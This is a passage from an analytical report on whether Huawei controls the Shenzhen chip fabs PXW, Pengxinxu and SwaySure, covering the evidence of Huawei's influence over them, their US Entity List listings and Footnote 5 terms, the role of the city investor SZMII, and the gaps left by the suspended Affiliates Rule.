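When analysts take apart Huawei's best products, they find chips from SMIC. TechInsights traced the Kirin 9030 phone processor to SMIC in December 2025 and said it showed China's most advanced domestic chip manufacturing to date, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). Li and Yang identified the process as SMIC's third-generation 7 nm-class process in *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the Ascend 910C, an AI accelerator, uses SMIC's 7 nm process.

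This makes it unlikely that any of the three fabs was a major source of advanced processors for Huawei by mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about older chips, because analysts usually take apart flagship phones and accelerators. Pengxinxu could be supplying Huawei with 28 nm chips for routers or cars without outsiders noticing.

The newest claim about SwaySure is that it is planning a DRAM plant with Huawei and the government. DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) gave a target of 140,000 wafers a month, starting at 28 nm. That is a very large target for a newcomer. Wang put the capacity of Elpida, Sakamoto's old company, at about 185,000 wafers a month.

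A 28 nm start would also keep the plant's memory cells outside the US definition of advanced DRAM. In the usual layout, a cell covers about six times the square of the process's smallest feature:

6 × 28² ≈ 4,700 square nanometres, or 0.0047 square micrometres

The limit is 0.0026, assuming "28 nm" refers to the actual feature size, which is not always true of process names. Stacking the dies could still take the product over the limits on density or vertical connections.

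The claim that Huawei is building its own DRAM fab is weakly supported. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* traces the details to semiconductor analysts posting on X and calls the story a rumour. Huawei denies it. Chinese coverage from June 2022, which the congressional letter cites, said SwaySure would start trial production in early 2024, so the company's plans have not reliably predicted its output.

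it-daily's *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure* gives the purpose of the new plant as supplying memory for Huawei's AI accelerators. Huawei is already getting high-bandwidth memory from somewhere. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in November that Huawei was shipping it without naming a source, and that no Chinese maker was producing it in volume yet.

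SwaySure could be the source, but there is better evidence for CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Han and Li reported in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* (October 2025) that CXMT had sent Huawei samples made on a 16 nm process. Huawei is also researching advanced memory itself and will present some of that work at a chip conference in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). That could mean Huawei designs the memory and another company makes it.

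### Customer or controller

Most of the reported links, such as those through staff, would exist whether Huawei controlled these fabs or just badly needed their chips. Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* describes a team of Huawei engineers who went to Jiangyin to turn SJ Semiconductor, a little-known chip-packaging company, into a competitive supplier. Huawei evidently does this for companies it wants to buy from, so its engineers at PXW or SwaySure would show close cooperation, but not control. Managers are stronger evidence of control than engineers, especially if they still work for Huawei and expect to go back.

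The fabs' location is weak evidence of Huawei's role, since a Shenzhen investor would naturally build in Shenzhen. Patent transfers are solid evidence of a relationship, but the known ones went to SiCarrier and not to any of the fabs. Large orders give a customer leverage, and a fab that sells nearly everything to Huawei would find it hard to refuse a request. But the fab's owner could still replace the management, look for other customers or close the plant.

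No public evidence shows who appoints the general manager, approves machine orders, chooses the process or covers losses at PXW, Pengxinxu or SwaySure. Evidence of this kind would be needed to show that Huawei controls the fabs. It would also help to know whether they could accept a large order from one of Huawei's competitors. A management agreement between Huawei and SZMII would probably settle the question, as would purchasing records showing that Huawei staff chose machines for a fab Huawei doesn't own, but neither is public.

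Huawei still seems likely to have a large say in at least PXW and SwaySure. Bloomberg and the Financial Times reached similar conclusions using different methods, and Lin's sources gave a similar account of PXW's management. The evidence of Huawei's influence over Pengxinxu is weaker. Pengxinxu bought a lot of machines and appears on everyone's list, but no one has publicly identified a Huawei manager, patent or contract there.

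## What the US listings say and what they leave out

The US listings settle few questions about Huawei's role, even though US officials can see intelligence and licence applications that reporters can't. The US government gave a one- or two-sentence reason for listing each fab, published no evidence, and didn't mention SZMII or any other shareholder.

### PXW in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed PXW on 16 December 2022, in a rule that added 36 organisations. BIS wrote that PXW "represents a risk of diversion to a party on the BIS Entity List". Diversion means that goods sold to one buyer end up with another who couldn't have bought them directly.

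BIS did not name the party. It was probably Huawei, since Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Huawei would buy most or all of PXW's output. But BIS named Huawei elsewhere in the same rule, where it listed the memory maker YMTC over the risk of diversion to Huawei and Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker. Perhaps BIS's information about PXW was less certain, or came from a source it wanted to protect.

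It is also unclear what PXW might divert. BIS could have meant machines that PXW would buy and pass on to a Huawei plant. It could equally have meant chips, because most chips made for Huawei with American tools have needed a US licence since 2020.

PXW's listing came with a presumption of denial for licence applications, but some foreign-made machines were still outside US export rules. BIS extended the licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods for several AI chip companies in the same batch, but not for PXW.

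### Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Footnote 5

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 organisations to its Entity List, including Pengxinxu and SwaySure. BIS gave the same reason for listing these two and eight other companies, among them the toolmaker SiCarrier, its spin-off Yuliangsheng and the Qingdao fab SiEn. It wrote that they posed a "significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to support China's goal of making advanced-node chips domestically for military modernisation.

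BIS now named Huawei, but it was still describing a risk. It didn't say that Huawei owned or ran any of the ten companies, or that any of them had made an advanced chip. BIS also used the same wording for all ten, so readers can't tell from it what each company had done. A DRAM maker and a toolmaker would help Huawei in very different ways.

Both fabs also received Footnote 5. An ordinary Entity List entry covers American goods and foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of American content, so a machine built abroad with few American parts may not be covered. Footnote 5 closes some of that gap by covering certain chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology or software, and by tightening the test for American content in such equipment. BIS made a large exception for shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, the home countries of Tokyo Electron and ASML.

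BIS uses the footnote for companies it thinks are making advanced-node chips or might start to. The same rule added the footnote to the existing entries for PXW, SMIC and several SMIC subsidiaries. US concern about PXW had therefore extended beyond diversion to the chips PXW itself might make.

| | Listed | Footnote 5 | How BIS reviews licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | 16 December 2022 | Added 2 December 2024 | Presumption of denial for everything |
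| Pengxinxu | 2 December 2024 | From the start | Presumption of denial for a named set of tools, case by case for other items |
| SwaySure | 2 December 2024 | From the start | Same as Pengxinxu |

The named set covers specified types of chipmaking and inspection equipment. For anything else, such as an older machine, a supplier to Pengxinxu or SwaySure has some chance of getting a licence, while a supplier to PXW has almost none. BIS didn't explain the difference. It may have wanted to let the two newer entries keep running ordinary production lines, but being newer wasn't enough to get the milder terms, since SiEn, also a newer entry, got the same blanket presumption of denial as PXW.

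### Shared addresses and a Huawei alias

Each entry includes addresses and aliases, which help suppliers recognise the company. One of PXW's two listed addresses is Building D of the Zhongke Valley industrial park in Pinghu, and SiCarrier's entry includes Building 6 of the same park. Pengxinxu and SwaySure share an office building at 328 Mintang Road in Longhua, which PXW's entry does not list.

Like the shared office, this is weak evidence about who runs the companies, but it would have helped suppliers. Anyone who looked up PXW's address after December 2022 had reason to question an order from Building 6, but SiCarrier was not added to the list for two more years.

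BIS listed "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" and "Huawei Starlight Department" among SiCarrier's aliases, which implies that SiCarrier had operated as part of Huawei or used the name of a Huawei unit. The aliases suggest a closer tie to Huawei than the patent transfers do, and they fit TrendForce's description of SiCarrier as a spin-off from a Huawei lab. However, BIS didn't say where it found the names, and Huawei denies any affiliation. None of the three fabs has a Huawei name among its aliases.

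### How a new company gets ahead of the list

The gap in the controls works like this:

1. SZMII, which is not on the Entity List, sets up a company. Huawei holds no declared shares, so a supplier that checks the owners finds only the city.
2. The new company can order any goods that don't need a licence for other reasons. If it plans to start at 28 nm, the control on advanced-node fabs doesn't apply to it yet.
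3. US officials learn about the company, agree on a reason and list it. Suppliers then need a licence to deal with that company.
4. SZMII's other companies keep buying. As Kelley Drye's *Decoding BIS’s New 50 Percent Rule* explains, BIS treated the subsidiaries, parents and sisters of a listed company as legally distinct, so its restrictions didn't apply to them.

The US listed PXW about 18 months after its founding in June 2021. It listed SwaySure in December 2024, about 33 months after that company's founding in March 2022 and nearly 24 months after listing PXW. Pengxinxu's founding date is unconfirmed, but it seems to have existed by August 2023, which would be at least 15 months before its listing.

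US officials were weighing sanctions on SwaySure and Pengxinxu in March 2024 but had made no final decision, according to the South China Morning Post. The listings came almost nine months later. In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in a letter, published by the committee's Democrats, that "drawn-out negotiations" with allies were letting Huawei stockpile machines, but they gave no figures. They also argued that if PXW posed a risk of diversion, its sister companies would pose the same risk.

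At least one reported sister company, the toolmaker Pengjin, was also missing from the 140 names listed in December 2024. Mobile World Live named it among the companies that might be listed in March, and Tsai and Li later reported that SZMII wholly owned it. BIS may have lacked the evidence to list Pengjin or considered it less important.

We know little about what the fabs bought while they were unlisted. The best evidence is the toolmakers' sales data for 2022–2024, which shows that Pengxinxu and SwaySure were both major customers. They were listed near the end of that period, so they probably made most of those purchases before then. The public summary doesn't give the amounts or the types of machine. No source shows what PXW bought in the 18 months before it was listed.

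Patel and colleagues called this pattern whack-a-mole. But being unlisted did not fully protect a company. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* summarises BIS's guidance that a supplier may not sell to any company, "affiliated or not", that it has reason to know is a front for a listed one. So if a toolmaker had known that SwaySure was buying machines on Huawei's behalf, the sale would probably have been illegal even in 2022. The gap therefore depends on Huawei having no role, or at least one that is hard to prove.

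### SZMII's own status

Neither SZMII nor its subsidiary Shenchao is among the 140 organisations BIS added to its list in December 2024. BIS did add two investment firms in the same rule, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, so it was willing to list investors. BIS said it listed the two firms because they helped the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chipmaking capability, with the aim of moving those companies to China.

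That precedent only partly fits SZMII, which is known for founding fabs in China. BIS would need a different reason to list it, perhaps the one it gave for Pengxinxu and SwaySure. In their letter, members of Congress described SZMII as ultimately controlling all three fabs, but they asked for action against the fabs, not SZMII.

SZMII is most likely still unlisted in December 2026. The seven companies added to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 are in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). BIS may have added Chinese organisations in other rules since December 2024, but the listing of a large city investor would probably have received wide coverage.

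### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to stop relying on listing companies by name. Its rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), automatically restricts any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. BIS said it adopted the rule partly because new companies were being created to evade the list, and that pursuing them one at a time took substantial effort.

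The rule adds together the stakes held by listed companies. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so Company C is restricted under the stricter of the two listed owners' terms. If Company C owns half of Company D, the rule covers Company D too.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025, originally for one year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) connected the extension to the US-China trade truce. As of December 2026, the rule remains suspended, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

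Even in force, it would not have closed the gap that SZMII's fabs used. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) notes that the rule applies downward, from a listed company to the companies it owns, and doesn't extend to parents. This is how it would apply if the reported shareholdings are still correct:

| If this company is listed | The rule also restricts | The rule doesn't reach |
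|---|---|---|
| PXW | Companies that PXW owns at least half of | Shenchao, SZMII, Pengxinxu, SwaySure |
| Shenchao | PXW and Founder Microelectronics | SZMII and companies held outside Shenchao |
| SZMII | Shenchao, PXW, Pengxinxu, SwaySure, Pengjin | Shenzhen SASAC and the city's other investors |
| Huawei | Companies that Huawei owns at least half of | All three fabs, if Huawei holds no shares |

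The last row is the most important because the rule is based on ownership. Huawei could appoint every manager at a fab without triggering it, as long as the city held the shares. BIS said that overlapping boards or other signs of control are a "red flag" that requires suppliers to investigate further, but they don't automatically create a licence requirement.

Shareholdings could determine whether the rule covers the memory plant that Huawei and SwaySure are reportedly building (Huawei denies it). The rule would cover a joint venture owned 20% by Huawei and 30% by SwaySure, because both are listed and their stakes add up to 50%, but not one owned 60% directly by SZMII and 40% by Huawei. While the rule is suspended, neither joint venture would be restricted automatically.

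### Whether to list a city investor

Listing SZMII now would have very little direct effect on the fabs. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the restrictions would apply to SZMII but not to its subsidiaries, and an investment company buys few chipmaking machines. A listing also wouldn't stop SZMII from investing in new companies, because the Entity List restricts goods and technology, not Chinese capital.

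SZMII's listing would matter much more if the rule came back. Any company at least half owned by SZMII would then be restricted from the day it was founded, even if US officials didn't know about it. Such a fab would not get the 18 or 33 months that PXW and SwaySure had before they were listed.

The gap in the listings is probably narrower than it looks, because other controls apply whoever owns the buyer. The most advanced tools need a licence for any fab in China, and so does anything knowingly sent to an advanced-node fab. A new company therefore mostly gains access to equipment for older processes. The gap still matters because PXW reportedly planned to move beyond 28 nm, and many of the machines it needed would already be installed by the time the advanced-node control applied.

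A second problem is that Chinese cities commonly invest in industry. The Hurun Research Institute found that local state investors had backed 212 of 350 private Chinese unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion), according to 中山网's *地方国资投资排行榜出炉，深圳位列第二* (2026). Shenzhen's state investors had backed 134 of them. Public ownership is therefore poor evidence of a secret Huawei project, and it would be impractical for the US to list every city that funds chips.

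SZMII is more unusual because it has reportedly owned several fabs outright, and US officials have linked all of them to listed companies. That doesn't show that SZMII founded them for Huawei. Bloomberg's sources said SZMII had orders to support Huawei specifically, but BIS would presumably want better evidence than that before listing SZMII.

The third objection is that listing SZMII could restrict unrelated companies. Under the Affiliates Rule, a listing would restrict every company at least half owned by SZMII, whatever it made. SZMII's holdings include a biotechnology subsidiary and Founder Microelectronics, which has no reported link to Huawei. 证券时报's *深圳市重大产业生态基金正式注册设立 总规模100亿元* also reports that a 10 billion yuan industry fund associated with SZMII has been registered.

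Small stakes, such as SZMII's 9.7% of the leasing company, don't trigger the rule unless other listed owners bring the total to 50%. A restricted affiliate can also ask the committee that manages the list to exclude it, and BIS expected about 30 such requests a year. The company would remain restricted while it waited, and it would have to convince the committee that it posed no significant risk of diversion. A biotechnology company could probably do that, but a chipmaker like Founder Microelectronics might struggle.

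BIS could instead write rules based on a company's parent without listing the parent. It did this in November 2026 for remote computing. That rule covers data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A similar test would be useless for fabs in Shenzhen, since nearly every Chinese fab has a Chinese parent. A narrower version could require a licence for any company whose parent also owns a listed fab. This would cover SwaySure and Pengxinxu, but also Founder Microelectronics.

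Shenzhen could get around both approaches by using another investor. It could move a fab's shares out of SZMII, or found the next fab through a company with no listed holdings. Hurun counted 27 state investors behind Shenzhen's 134 unicorns, so the city would have plenty to choose from.
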